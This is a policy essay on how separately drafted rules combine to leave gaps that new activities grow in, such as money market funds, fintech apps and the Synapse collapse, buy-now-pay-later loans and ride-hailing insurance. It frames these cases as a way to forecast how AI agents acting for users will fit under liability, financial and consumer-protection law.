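# Forecasting what AI agents will do in the gaps between liability, financial and consumer-protection law

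## How rules written separately combine to allow new activities

Legislatures, regulators and courts make rules one at a time, usually to deal with an immediate problem, but people and companies are subject to all of those rules at once. Sometimes several rules together leave room for an activity that none of their drafters considered. Online lending, ride-hailing and crypto tokens all grew partly in such gaps. AI agents, which are AI systems that buy, pay or sign up for things on someone's behalf, now operate under laws written with people and firms in mind, and it is not yet clear which new activities those laws will permit.

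The American money market fund is an older, well-documented example. The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and directed the Federal Reserve to cap the rates that banks paid on savings. According to an influential theory of the time, banks had helped cause the Depression by bidding too hard for deposits. For thirty years the caps, set by the Federal Reserve's Regulation Q, hardly mattered. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) reports that in 1936 Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, paid less than 0.25 per cent, while banks could pay savers up to 2.5 per cent. By 1966 bills paid nearly 5 per cent, and the caps had begun to constrain banks.

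Investment-fund law allowed a fund to pool small sums, buy Treasury bills and large bank certificates, and pass on the interest. Customers bought shares rather than making deposits, so Regulation Q's caps on deposit interest did not apply. The first such fund opened in 1972. From 1974 funds began to let customers write cheques against their shares, and they kept the share price at one dollar, so a holding worked much like a bank balance. The Bowery Savings Bank asked the Justice Department whether this broke the 1933 ban on deposit services outside banks. In 1979 the department answered that it did not, because the customers were shareholders who carried the risk that the investments would lose value, and the cheque-writing was a "formality". Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) counts 36 funds in 1975 and 649 in 1990.

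Neither set of rules would have produced this alone. Without the caps, banks would have paid market rates and few savers would have moved their money to a fund. Small savers also needed a lawful way to pool their investments, or they would have had to keep their money in the banks.

### Regimes, triggers and gaps

Banking law and investment-fund law are two regimes, or bodies of rules, each with its own purpose, vocabulary, and regulator or courts. A rule applies only to activities that fall within its trigger, the legal category specified in the rule. The trigger for Regulation Q was "deposit", and a fund share was not a deposit.

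Each legal regime defines its own terms, so two regimes can classify the same thing differently. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, describes financial instruments that count as debt under tax law and as equity under bank capital rules, so the issuer gets the better treatment under both. Cauble does not think the inconsistency is a problem in itself, and that seems right, since tax collectors and bank supervisors want to know different things about the same instrument.

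An exemption is a class of firms or acts that a rule would otherwise cover but expressly leaves out. Exemptions tend to outlive the situation that prompted them. American copyright law once excused "coin-operated machines" from the fees due for playing music in public, because lawmakers had penny arcades in mind. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) recounts how the exemption then also covered the jukeboxes of the 1920s.

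A gap is an activity that triggers no regime's rules, or triggers only rules that do not address the harm. Money market funds were the second kind. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated them, and John Hawke, a former head of one of the federal bank regulators, argued that they should therefore not be called "shadow banks". The economist Edward Kane disagreed in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (2012). Money market funds are vulnerable to runs. If a fund pays out one dollar a share when its assets are worth slightly less, the first customers to leave get everything and the last ones absorb the loss. Banks protect against runs by holding reserves and capital and paying for deposit insurance, but the funds did none of these things. In September 2008 one fund lost money on the debt of the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers. Investors then pulled over $400 billion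 out of funds that held corporate as well as government debt, and the Federal Reserve had to make emergency loans.

An overlap, the opposite of a gap, occurs when two sets of rules apply to the same activity and require different things. For example, anti-money-laundering rules require a bank to keep a customer's records for years, while privacy law may give that customer the right to have personal data erased. Legislators usually resolve this conflict with an exemption.

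### Three triggers and an agent

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent takes actions, with little step-by-step instruction. If someone asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon, a chatbot lists flights, while an agent picks one, fills in the passenger's details and pays. The company that makes the system is its provider, and the person or company that puts it to use is its deployer.

This section uses "capability" more broadly than most writing on AI, to mean what an agent can do given both its skill and the accounts, contracts and laws that let it act. A model may handle a checkout page perfectly and still be unable to buy anything because it has no card, the shop blocks automated visitors, or the bank refuses the payment. Removing the last of these obstacles creates a new capability without any improvement in the model. Money market funds arrived in much the same way, since pooling Treasury bills took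 no great invention in 1972.

Three regimes matter most for such an agent, and each starts from a different trigger.

Liability law determines who pays for harm after it happens. It usually requires either a person who failed in a duty of care to others or a product that was defective when it left its maker. An agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so an injured party has to find fault with a person or company involved, such as the user who gave a loose instruction, the deployer who gave the agent a payment card, or the provider who trained the model. All of them may have acted reasonably. A product defect is difficult to prove because the same system can respond differently to the same request, and the harmful step may have depended on a web page the provider never saw. Courts have also disagreed for decades over whether software is a product.

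Under financial regulation the trigger is a type of firm or a listed activity, such as taking deposits, transmitting money or giving investment advice for pay. Whoever does the listed thing needs a licence, and duties come with the licence. An agent that spends through its user's own bank card may never hold the money, and so may do nothing on the list while it decides where every pound goes. The bank has the licence but makes none of the choices. (Customers of several American fintech apps learned in 2024, when the intermediary Synapse failed, how much can hang on a firm that is not itself a bank.)

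Consumer protections such as price disclosures, cancellation rights, warnings and confirmation buttons assume that a human is informed and consents. When an AI agent shops, the software reads the terms and presses the button, and the human may have agreed only to the general task. Much of the dispute over who bears losses from agents' payments is about whether agreeing to the task covers a particular wrong purchase.

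A court can generally find somebody to hold responsible for what an AI agent does, but it has to stretch an existing legal category to do so. There is no reason to expect a judge in a negligence case, a banking supervisor and a consumer agency to stretch their separate categories in compatible ways.

### Why combinations escape review

If twenty rules bear on an activity, they make 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. Adding a twenty-first rule creates 20 new pairs, which a diligent drafter could check in a week, and 190 new groups of three, which nobody will check. The money market fund depended on at least four rules: the interest caps, the legal meaning of "deposit", the law permitting pooled funds, and a minimum purchase size for Treasury bills.

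The government raised the minimum purchase for Treasury bills partly to stop small savers from escaping the caps by buying bills directly. But the higher minimum made pooled funds a more valuable way around the caps, because a fund could meet the minimum when a household could not.

Agencies consult each other when drafting rules, and government lawyers compare each new rule with existing ones to find conflicts. This comparison is good at finding contradictions but poor at finding gaps, because neither rule mentions the activity in question. In the money market case, each official could also give a correct answer without addressing the combined effect of the rules. The Justice Department's 1979 interpretation of "deposit" was reasonable, but it did not settle whether the country wanted uninsured bank accounts.

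Most combinations are harmless, so the raw count overstates the work of reviewing them. A rule on food labels, for example, doesn't interact with a rule on pilots' rest hours. The harder problem is that a harmless combination can become important while the law stays the same. The 1933 caps on deposit interest rates and the main investment-fund statute, which dates from 1940, coexisted for three decades before anyone opened a money market fund. A complete review in 1941 would have found nothing worth reporting, because the combination became profitable only after interest rates rose. *Regulation and Deregulation*, an essay published by the Virginia Law Review, starts from the same episode to discuss the difficulty of distinguishing deregulation from changes that happen outside the rules.

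Delay can also make a new activity harder to stop. US deposit insurance covers each customer up to a limit at each bank. The company Promontory built a network that split large deposits into pieces below the limit and spread them over many banks, so a single customer could insure as much as $50 million. By 2012 more than 3,000 institutions had joined. Kane commented that volume on this scale amounts to a squatter's right, because authorities are reluctant to undo an innovation that so many people already use.

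### Four accounts of how gaps open and close

Regulatory arbitrage, the most familiar idea scholars have applied to this subject, means arranging an activity so that it keeps its economic substance but falls under a lighter rule. The law professor Victor Fleischer gave the concept its fullest treatment in 2010. In one of his examples, which Pollman repeats, a company that would run best as a Delaware corporation incorporates in Bermuda to save on taxes. The move is rational as long as the savings exceed the extra costs of doing business that way.

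Regulatory arbitrage persists because competition does not eliminate it. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) gives the example of a financial institution that buys a $100 share and must set aside capital that costs it another dollar. A derivative contract with identical gains and losses carries half the capital charge, so the same economic position costs $101 in one form and $100.50 in the other. Ordinary arbitrage, buying the cheaper asset and selling the more expensive one, closes a price difference, but it cannot close this one because the regulation creates it and only a political decision can remove it.

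Regulatory arbitrage yields a definite forecast: where two equivalent activities carry different regulatory costs, business will gradually move to the one with lower costs and stay there until the rule changes. Fleischer listed five constraints on this movement: anti-avoidance rules, transaction costs, professional reputation, ethics and politics. He thought the professional and ethical constraints were nearly trivial in practice. The forecast requires two activities to compare, which limits its use when an activity is new. It also assumes deliberate planning, but a provider whose shopping agent happens to match no licence category may never have restructured anything to get there. *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Murray, 2026) finds little agreement on what the term covers and warns that its broadest uses encourage a fatalism in which all regulation is futile.

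Kane's own contribution, in the April 1976 lecture *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil*, was to argue that controls and market responses follow each other in a cycle. A group unhappy with some market outcome wins a control on other people's behaviour. Those people look for ways round it, and the longer the control lasts, the more ways they find and the more customers hear about them. Officials blame the avoidance on faulty enforcement and extend the control, which sets off a new search. The coalition behind the control breaks up only when the costs are plain to ordinary voters.

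Kane used money market funds as an illustration, and his forecast for them can be checked against what happened. He noted that they held $3.7 billion in December 1975 and threatened to "double and triple in size". By the early 1980s, according to Time's *The Savings Revolution*, they had more than 6 million shareholders and $117.8 billion, over ten times what a tripling would have given. Kane was right that the funds would grow, but the amount depended on how far interest rates would climb, which the theory does not predict.

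The cycle also doesn't determine how lawmakers will respond once the avoidance becomes obvious. In 1980 they could have extended the interest caps to money market funds. Instead, the Federal Reserve advised loosening the caps on banks, and Congress agreed, though the ban on interest for demand deposits survived until 2011. In 1981 Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, asked Congress to make the funds hold reserves as banks did, calling this "closing a gap". Congress refused. After the 2008 run, the SEC let funds charge fees or block withdrawals in a crisis. The prospect of a block made the next run, in 2020, worse, and the SEC largely withdrew the idea in 2023. Kane wrote in 2012 that avoidance comes quickly and new regulation slowly, and that the timing and location of the moves "cannot be fully known in advance".

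The best statistical test of the cycle is *Explaining the Life Cycle of Bank-Sponsored Money Market Funds* (2024), by Jacewitz, Pogach and colleagues. It treats arbitrage as one stage in Kane's larger sequence and follows the funds that banks set up for institutional customers. Banks that relied more on business deposits, on which they could not pay interest, were more likely to start a fund. From 2010 to 2013, while new rules were making sponsorship more expensive for banks in particular, banks closed their funds more often than other sponsors did. From 2014 to 2016, when the SEC's reforms affected investors in both kinds of fund, the difference disappeared. These results fit Kane's account, but they also fit the simpler view that firms leave a business when its costs rise. Jacewitz and colleagues conjecture that stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, could be the next substitute.

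In 2003, the law professor William Buzbee examined why a regulatory gap can stay open even when many bodies could close it. He compared the situation to a commons, a shared pasture that everyone uses and nobody maintains. When several regulators could act on a problem but none has the lead, each has little reason to go first, because the public is unlikely to blame any one of them for the problem and other agencies' decisions may undermine whatever it does. The chapter *A Biotechnology "Regulatory Commons" Problem* applies this idea to Hawai'i, where mismatched and overlapping jurisdictions hampered regulation at the federal, state and local levels.

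Buzbee's theory implies that regulators should be most likely to do nothing where responsibility is most divided, which is worrying for AI agents, given the three regimes above. The history of money market funds only partly supports the theory. Regulators considered limiting the funds in 1976 and decided against it, and Henderson's *To Regulate or Not to Regulate* argues that this choice narrowed the options of later regulators. The refusal of Volcker's request, after the SEC and the industry had lobbied against it, was also a deliberate decision. Neglect and deliberate permission look the same from outside, but Buzbee's theory explains only neglect. It also doesn't predict which activity will be neglected, or when a scandal will be large enough to make one agency take responsibility.

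The last idea, the "pacing problem", is that technology changes faster than law. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, attributes this to bank managers adapting better than the managers of several competing agencies. When change speeds up and the future becomes harder to predict, banks respond sooner and regulators later, so the lag should grow with the rate of change. This is the least precise of the four ideas for forecasting, since it applies equally to every new technology and doesn't point to any particular rule. It also puts too much weight on invention. In the 1970s, it was mainly interest rates that moved faster than the law. AI models are certainly improving quickly, but what an agent can do also changes when a card network rewrites its terms or a shop stops blocking automated customers, and an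 analyst who watches only the models will miss those changes.

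## Fintech: card-fee caps, instalment loans and the failure of Synapse

The best-known American fintech (financial technology) products are phone apps that offer an account and a debit card, although the companies behind them are not banks. Like the money market funds of the 1970s, these apps grew alongside a price control on banks, in this case a cap on the fees that banks collect from shops.

### A fee cap that left out small banks

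When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee, called interchange, to the bank that issued the card and recovers it from the shop. The card networks, chiefly Visa and Mastercard, set the rates. *Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets* (Mukharlyamov and Sarin, 2019) puts the fee before regulation at 1 to 3 per cent of the purchase. For some shops, card fees were the largest cost after wages. Critics argued that processing a $100 payment could not cost a hundred times as much as processing a $1 payment.

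Senator Dick Durbin's amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required debit card fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to the cost of the transaction. The Federal Reserve implemented this as a cap of 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the purchase, with one more cent for banks that run approved fraud controls. The cap took effect in October 2011 and applies only to banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

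Supporters of the Durbin amendment expected shops to pay lower card fees and pass the savings on in lower prices. The exemption was meant to protect community banks' card income, and the main doubt at the time was whether it would work. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned senators in February 2011 that it might not, because shops could refuse the more expensive cards and networks might not keep separate rates for exempt banks. The networks did keep separate rates, and small banks continued to earn roughly the old fees.

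The table below follows a $100 purchase. Mukharlyamov and Sarin use a round 2 per cent for the uncapped fee. In *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, fintech consultant Matthew Goldman puts the fee in the years before the cap at 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, and the middle column uses 1.2 per cent.

| | Capped bank | Exempt bank at 1.2% | Exempt bank at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
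| Customer's bank collects | $0.27 | $1.20 | $2.00 |
| Left for the shop, before its other card costs | $99.73 | $98.80 | $98.00 |
| Customer's bank collects on eight such purchases | $2.16 | $9.60 | $16.00 |

The capped banks lost about $6.5 billion in fees and, by Mukharlyamov and Sarin's estimate, recovered nearly all of it from their account holders. The share of basic checking accounts with no monthly charge fell from 60 to 20 per cent. The average monthly charge rose from $4.34 to $7.44, and the minimum balance needed to avoid it rose by about a quarter, so poorer customers paid most of the increase.

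At those rates, card fees could fund a free account. If a customer makes eight $100 purchases a month, a capped bank collects $2.16 from shops and $7.44 from the customer, for a total of $9.60. An exempt bank at the lower rate collects the same $9.60 from shops alone, so it can waive the monthly charge.

Shoppers saw little of the promised saving. Mukharlyamov and Sarin studied petrol stations, where card fees are a large cost and prices are easy to compare, and found that only the stations with the largest savings cut their prices in the first six months. This finding does not cover later price cuts. In a 2014 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, which Goldman cites, three-quarters of merchants reported no change in prices, 23 per cent reported an increase and 2 per cent a cut.

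The evidence that the cap raised bank charges is fairly strong. Mukharlyamov and Sarin compared banks above and below the $10 billion threshold, before and after 2011, and got nearly the same result when they excluded the very largest banks. They did not measure how many customers then left for an app.

### A small bank behind the app

A small bank could collect the higher fee but had few customers, while an app company could find customers but had no licence to take deposits. American banking law allows a bank to use outside companies to find and serve its customers. The partner bank held the deposits, issued the card and collected the interchange, then passed much of it to the app company, which ran the app and the advertising. Because the cap depended on the size of the issuing bank, an app with millions of customers could collect the exempt rate as long as its partner bank stayed under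 $10 billion in assets. This was a simple form of regulatory arbitrage, since the same payment earned more when a smaller bank issued the card.

The arrangement also needed deposit insurance, because few people would move their wages to an unfamiliar app without it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures each depositor for up to $250,000 at each bank. When someone such as a trustee or broker holds an account for other people, FDIC rules let the insurance pass through to each of them, provided that records show who they are and how much each one owns. Someone other than the bank can keep these records. An app company could therefore pool ten thousand customers' money in one account "for the benefit of" them all, and still offer each one full cover if the bank failed.

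Goldman was working at the prepaid-card company Green Dot in 2006. He recalls that its partners then included Citibank and General Electric's card bank, whose staff could supervise what Green Dot was building. After the cap, consultants urged community banks to enter this business for the fees. He counts about 70 banks that did so, and others count more than 100. One was Evolve Bank & Trust, which until 2017 was a small Arkansas bank and mortgage lender. Green Dot had charged customers about $5 a month, but new app companies such as Chime dropped the monthly charge.

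Goldman credits the fee cap for the fintech boom, and Reeve (2026), in *Durbin's Ripple*, likewise argues that the cap spurred it unintentionally. This is plausible but probably overstates how much of the growth the cap caused. Goldman also says that cheaper technology and millions of dollars of venture capital helped make free accounts possible, and he concedes that fintech would have grown without Durbin, perhaps at a different pace. The fee difference explains why so many app companies went to small banks much better than it explains why so many people wanted an app.

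### Synapse and its ledger

Community banks rarely had the software to connect to dozens of apps, and new app companies did not want to negotiate with a bank and build the link themselves. Synapse Financial Technologies, a Californian company, sold the connection to both. It signed its first agreement with Evolve in April 2017 and came to serve roughly 100 fintech companies, according to the Reynolds Center's *The FDIC loophole* (2025). Its customers included the savings apps Juno and Yotta. Yotta's website offered the chance to win up to $10 million by saving in an "FDIC insured account".

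Synapse kept the ledger of how much money each customer owned. Suppose an app's ten thousand customers have deposited $5 million between them. The bank's books show a single account holding $5 million, while Synapse's ledger shows $420 for one customer, $1,310 for another, and so on. When the first customer spends $20, her entry and the bank's total should both fall by $20. As long as the entries add up to the bank's total, all the customers can withdraw their money. If the entries add up to $400,000 more than the bank holds, $400,000 of customers' savings has nothing behind it, and the bank cannot tell from its own books whose savings those are.

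The arrangement became harder to follow in 2023. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) describes a new programme, run through a brokerage Synapse owned, that spread customers' money across several banks. Synapse advertised this as a way to get more deposit insurance, on the same principle as the Promontory network. A customer's savings might sit at AMG National Trust Bank while card payments and incoming wages still went through Evolve and outgoing transfers left through a third bank, Lineage. Synapse directed the movements between the banks and was responsible for tracking every customer's share. A Yotta customer would see only Evolve's name in the app.

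Mikula (2025), in *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout*, cites a November 2022 email in which an Evolve manager and Synapse's controller discussed discrepancies of hundreds of millions of dollars in the records. The CFPB alleges that by September 2023 both companies knew Evolve was holding tens of millions less than it should. Evolve's outside auditors nevertheless gave it clean opinions for every year from 2021 to 2024. Todd Baker, a banking specialist at Columbia University, told Mikula that an accounting audit does not directly capture this kind of risk.

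Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and hoped to sell its business. The buyer insisted that Synapse and Evolve first settle their dispute and fully fund the accounts at Evolve, but they could not. On 11 May Synapse stopped sending Evolve its daily ledger reports and let the bank's access to an online dashboard lapse. Evolve then froze all activity for customers served through Synapse, and Lineage did the same. Tens of thousands of people could not use their cards or receive their wages. Some told the CFPB that they could not buy food or pay their rent.

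On 24 May the court appointed Jelena McWilliams, who had chaired the FDIC until 2022, as trustee. She first estimated that the banks held about $180 million, against the $265 million that Synapse's ledger showed as owed to customers (Wang 2024, for S&P Global). Later counts found $219 million at the banks. In November 2024, *Chapter 11 Twelfth Status Report* (McWilliams 2024) put the shortfall at between $65 million and $95 million. The banks had by then paid out $187 million, or 85 per cent of what they held.

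The 85 per cent is an average, and outcomes varied widely. Customers whose money was at AMG according to the ledger mostly got it back, while those who depended on Evolve's reconciliation often did not. One man was offered $128.68 against deposits of $94,468.92, according to NBC Connecticut, and Banking Dive saw screenshots of an offer of 84 cents against $10,328.

Nobody has established where the missing money went. Synapse's co-founder, Sankaet Pathak, blames Evolve. Evolve denies any shortfall at the bank in *An Open Letter to Our Open Banking Customers*. Finextra reported that the bank also told customers Synapse had moved more than $300 million of their funds to other banks in October and November 2023. A full reconciliation of all the banks' records against the ledger might settle the question. The Reynolds Center reports that one firm quoted $2 million to $3 million for the work, but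 the banks and app companies refused to pay, and Synapse's bankruptcy estate could not afford it.

### Why no regulator refunded the customers

Deposit insurance pays when a bank fails. Synapse, the company that failed, was not a bank and had no insurance, and all four banks that held the money stayed open. Pass-through insurance gives an app's customers the rights of ordinary depositors if the bank fails, but it doesn't cover the failure of a company between them and the bank. The judge, Martin Barash, said at a hearing in June 2024 that the apps' "end users" were really depositors and should get the same treatment, but he had no fund to pay them from.

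Because a brokerage was involved, McWilliams also asked whether the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a brokerage firm fails, would help. It covers securities and cash left with a broker to buy them, but these customers had deposited wages and savings.

The CFPB mainly supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the same threshold Congress set for capping card fees. All four banks were below it, so they could earn the higher fees and were also outside the CFPB's routine examinations. The Federal Reserve did supervise Evolve. Its examiners found in 2023 that Evolve managed the risks of its fintech partnerships poorly, and in June 2024, a month after the freeze, the Fed published an order requiring the bank to improve its controls. The order did not provide refunds to customers.

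The gap in the Synapse case is the same kind that exposed money market funds to runs. The Synapse accounts fell under banking, brokerage and consumer-finance law, but the rules that applied under each dealt with other harms. Banking law did not require a partner bank to keep its own list of the people whose money was in a pooled account.

Liability law has not filled the gap so far. Yotta sued Evolve for mismanaging its customers' money, but a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Evolve Bank Dodges Yotta Suit Over Synapse-Linked Funds Misuse* (2026), the judge did so because Yotta should have included Synapse as a defendant, though Synapse was bankrupt. Customers have a separate proposed class action in Colorado. AMG argued in March 2026 that it owed no obligations to people who were not its customers, according to Law360's *Margul et al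 v. Evolve Bank & Trust et al*. That is a serious argument on paper, because the account at AMG was in the name of Synapse's brokerage. The people whose money was in it might never have heard of AMG.

### The repairs

Within five months of the freeze, the FDIC proposed *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024), a rule that would require banks holding pooled accounts of this kind to record each owner and balance in a standard format and certify their compliance every year. The rule would not extend insurance to the failure of a middleman. But had it been in force, a supervised bank would have held a second copy of the ledger, and a mismatch like Evolve's would have been much harder to leave unresolved for a year.

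The FDIC's record-keeping proposal stalled after the change of administration in January 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to issue no new rules until his own appointees had reviewed them. That March the FDIC withdrew several other proposals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025) noted that the agency had neither withdrawn this one nor indicated how it would proceed. Travis Hill, who became acting chairman of the FDIC that January, had objected earlier that the proposal applied to every bank regardless of size, as Davis Polk (2024) recounts. His objection has some force, because fixed record-keeping costs are a greater burden for a small bank. But in this market the problem is at small banks, and a size threshold like the Durbin amendment's would have exempted all four banks in the Synapse case.

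The CFPB found an indirect way to compensate Synapse's customers. It could not supervise the banks, but Dodd-Frank also forbids unfair practices by a "service provider" to a consumer-finance company. In August 2025 the bureau sued Synapse under that provision for failing to keep adequate records, and Synapse agreed to a judgment with a one-dollar penalty. The penalty allowed payments from a fund Congress had created, which can pay victims only where the court has imposed a penalty. The fund holds penalties from all of the CFPB's cases, so fines on other companies would in effect compensate Synapse's customers.

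On 28 November 2025 the CFPB set aside $46,248,291 for customers who lost money in the Synapse failure. This was nearly all the money available, as the bureau's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026) shows a balance of $47.3 million two months earlier. The sum is roughly half to three-quarters of the bureau's estimate of the loss, $60 million to $90 million. Mikula observes that it also almost exactly matches the gap between the $265 million owed and the $219 million held. The bureau has not explained how it chose the figure.

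Customers did not receive the money when it was set aside. In May 2026 California's financial regulator, the DFPI, told customers in its *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026) that the claims process had not started. In August the case was still missing from the bureau's list of *Payments to harmed consumers by case*. Mikula calculated that in earlier cases the first payment came an average of 682 days after final judgment. The same delay here would put the first payment in late July 2027, more than three years after the freeze.

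The remedy also depended on a discretionary decision to sue. Americans for Financial Reform's *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026), a memo from a campaign group critical of the bureau's present leadership, counts 47 cases that the leadership has dismissed or terminated and one, the Synapse case, that it has begun.

### Weighing free accounts against the lost savings

At the average charge of $7.44 a month, a customer who moves to a free account saves about $89 a year. The Synapse shortfall therefore equals a year of bank charges for between 730,000 and 1.1 million people. Chime alone, which did not depend on Synapse, reported more than eight million active customers in 2025. By this rough estimate, the apps have saved their customers much more than Synapse's failure cost.

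The calculation overstates the benefit of the apps. Some of their customers would have kept a large enough balance at an ordinary bank to avoid the charge. The saving is also partly a transfer, because shops pay the higher fee each time someone uses an exempt bank's card, and may recover it from all their customers. The average also obscures how unevenly the losses fell. A saving of $89 a year is small next to a loss of $94,000, and the people who lost their savings had no way to see the risk. One Yotta saver, who was offered $500 of her savings, told the court, "We're not gamblers" (Fortune, 2025).

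Still, the free accounts came from the fee exemption, while the savings were lost because the bank had no duty to keep its own ledger. Congress or the FDIC could have required the ledger and left the free accounts alone, at some cost to the partner banks. The strongest argument against the whole arrangement is that the fee exemption attracted banks too small to manage it, which is Goldman's view of Evolve. That would justify stricter conditions for becoming a partner bank without requiring an end to partner banking.

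Ryan (2026), in *The 'FDIC illusion'*, reports that consumers trust non-bank payment companies as much as they trust banks, although these companies do not provide the same protection.

### Pay in four

"Buy now, pay later" loans grew in a gap in the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders tell consumers what credit costs. The Act mainly covers lenders that impose a finance charge or take repayment in more than four instalments, so a loan with no finance charge and four or fewer instalments generally falls outside it. The Federal Reserve added the instalment test because a shop could advertise goods on "interest-free" instalments and hide the interest in the price. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1973, in a case about magazine subscriptions that customers paid off over 30 months, and Congress then wrote it into the statute.

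A typical pay-in-four loan splits a $100 purchase into four payments of $25, the first at the checkout and the others at two-week intervals. The customer pays no interest, but the shop pays the lender a fee, usually higher than a card fee. As the Federal Reserve had feared, the cost of the credit is hidden in the shop's margin, but neither half of the trigger applies, because the customer pays no finance charge and makes only four payments. The Federal Reserve had set a specific number, so lenders knew exactly how many instalments they could offer. Five large lenders told the CFPB that they made 16.8 million such loans in 2019 and 180 million in 2021.

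In May 2024 the CFPB tried to regulate these loans under the same statute's credit card protections, which apply to any "credit device" with no minimum number of instalments. It issued an interpretive rule, an agency's reading of existing law, saying that a lender's digital account was such a device. Lenders would have had to investigate disputes, credit refunds for returned goods and send regular statements. A fintech trade association sued that October. In March 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, told the court that it planned to revoke the rule, and in May it withdrew the rule along with 66 other guidance documents.

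US federal disclosure law still does not cover ordinary interest-free loans repaid in four payments, though it covers the longer, interest-bearing loans that many of the same companies sell. California has treated the four-payment product as a loan that needs a licence since about 2020. New York passed a licensing law in 2025, but it takes effect only after the state regulator completes its rules.

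Britain had a wider exemption, for interest-free credit repaid within a year in no more than 12 instalments, which suited arrangements such as a club membership paid monthly. The government said in February 2021 that it would regulate buy now, pay later, and Parliament approved the change in 2025. Since 15 July 2026 lenders have needed authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority. They must check that a borrower can afford the loan, and customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman. Shops that lend their own money to their customers remain exempt, which gives large retailers a reason to do so.

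An instalment loan with six weeks of free credit clearly benefits a borrower who would otherwise carry the purchase on a credit card at 20 per cent or more. CFPB research from January 2025 found that borrowers defaulted on only about 2 per cent of these loans, but that 63 per cent of borrowers had more than one open at once at some point in the year, and a third had borrowed from several lenders. Few lenders reported the loans to credit bureaus, so a lender often could not see what an applicant already owed elsewhere. The harm is smaller and slower than the harm from a frozen account, and there is stronger evidence that people already short of money use these loans than that the loans cause financial trouble.

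## Gig work: employment tests, taxi licences and car insurance

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft match passengers with drivers who use their own cars. The companies set the fare and keep a share of it. While the fintech apps owed much of their income to a single statutory exemption, ride-hailing drew on four bodies of law, covering employment, taxis, car insurance and private arbitration, none of which was drafted with phone apps in mind.

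### What each body of law contributed

Employment law let the companies treat their drivers as independent contractors. According to a California State Assembly paper, employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and workers' compensation (insurance for injuries at work), but contractors are not. Until 2018 California's courts distinguished the two by weighing nine factors from a 1989 case about cucumber pickers, none of them decisive on its own. Uber drivers chose their hours and owned their cars, like contractors, but Uber set the fares and could close their accounts, like an employer. The companies therefore had a reasonable argument that drivers were contractors.

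Taxi licensing left room for ride-hailing. Cities licensed taxis, and many limited their number and fixed their fares. California's Public Utilities Commission separately licensed carriers that took passengers for pay "on a prearranged basis", according to a California Legislature (2014) committee analysis. That wording once distinguished a limousine booked by telephone from a cab hailed at the kerb. A ride booked by app two minutes ahead was also prearranged, so Uber, which began in 2010 with licensed limousine drivers, could offer something close to a taxi without the cities' limits on numbers. Its rivals Lyft and Sidecar then recruited ordinary motorists without limousine permits, and Uber followed. The commission fined all three companies, then in September 2013 created a new category for them, the "transportation network company", with no cap on cars.

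Part-time Uber drivers could start cheaply because they kept their existing personal car insurance. Insurers sell personal policies for commuting and errands, and commercial policies for carrying paying passengers. A limousine with up to seven passengers needed $750,000 of commercial liability cover.

Arbitration law helped the companies delay a general ruling on their drivers' status. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which Congress wrote mainly for disputes between merchants, requires courts to enforce agreements to use a private arbitrator. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the US Supreme Court let companies use such agreements to block customers' class actions, and in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) it let employers use them to block employees' class actions. Uber put an arbitration clause in its drivers' contracts. It had offered up to $100 million to settle a class action by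 Californian drivers, but the judge rejected the settlement as too low. After an appeals court broke up the class in 2018 because of the clause, Uber settled the remaining claims for $20 million. Drivers could still bring claims one at a time, but an arbitrator's decision binds only the two parties, so those claims could not settle the status of drivers in general.

The clause eventually became expensive for Uber, which had agreed to pay most of the fees for each arbitration. More than 60,000 drivers filed claims or threatened to, and in its 2019 share prospectus the company expected to spend between $146 million and $170 million on resolving most of them.

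### The uninsured wait between passengers

Insurers argued that a personal policy did not cover a driver who had the app on and was available for work but had no passenger. Insurance Journal's *California Legislator Introduces Ridesharing Bill* (2014) reported that personal policies were never meant for commercial use and specifically excluded carrying passengers for pay. Uber's own policy covered trips but not the time between them.

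On the evening of 31 December 2013 Syed Muzaffar, an Uber driver, hit a family on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco. He killed Sophia Liu, who was six, and injured her mother and her five-year-old brother. Uber closed Muzaffar's account and said it was not responsible, because he had no passenger. His lawyer told LAist (2014) that he was logged in and had just dropped one off.

The table shows who would have paid at each stage of a driver's evening.

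| | Driver's personal policy | Uber's policy in December 2013 | Companies' duty in California from July 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| App off | Pays | Nothing | None |
| App on, waiting for a request | Insurer could refuse | Nothing | $50,000 per injured person, $100,000 per accident, $30,000 for property, plus $200,000 of excess cover |
| On a trip | Insurer could refuse | Up to $1 million | $1 million |

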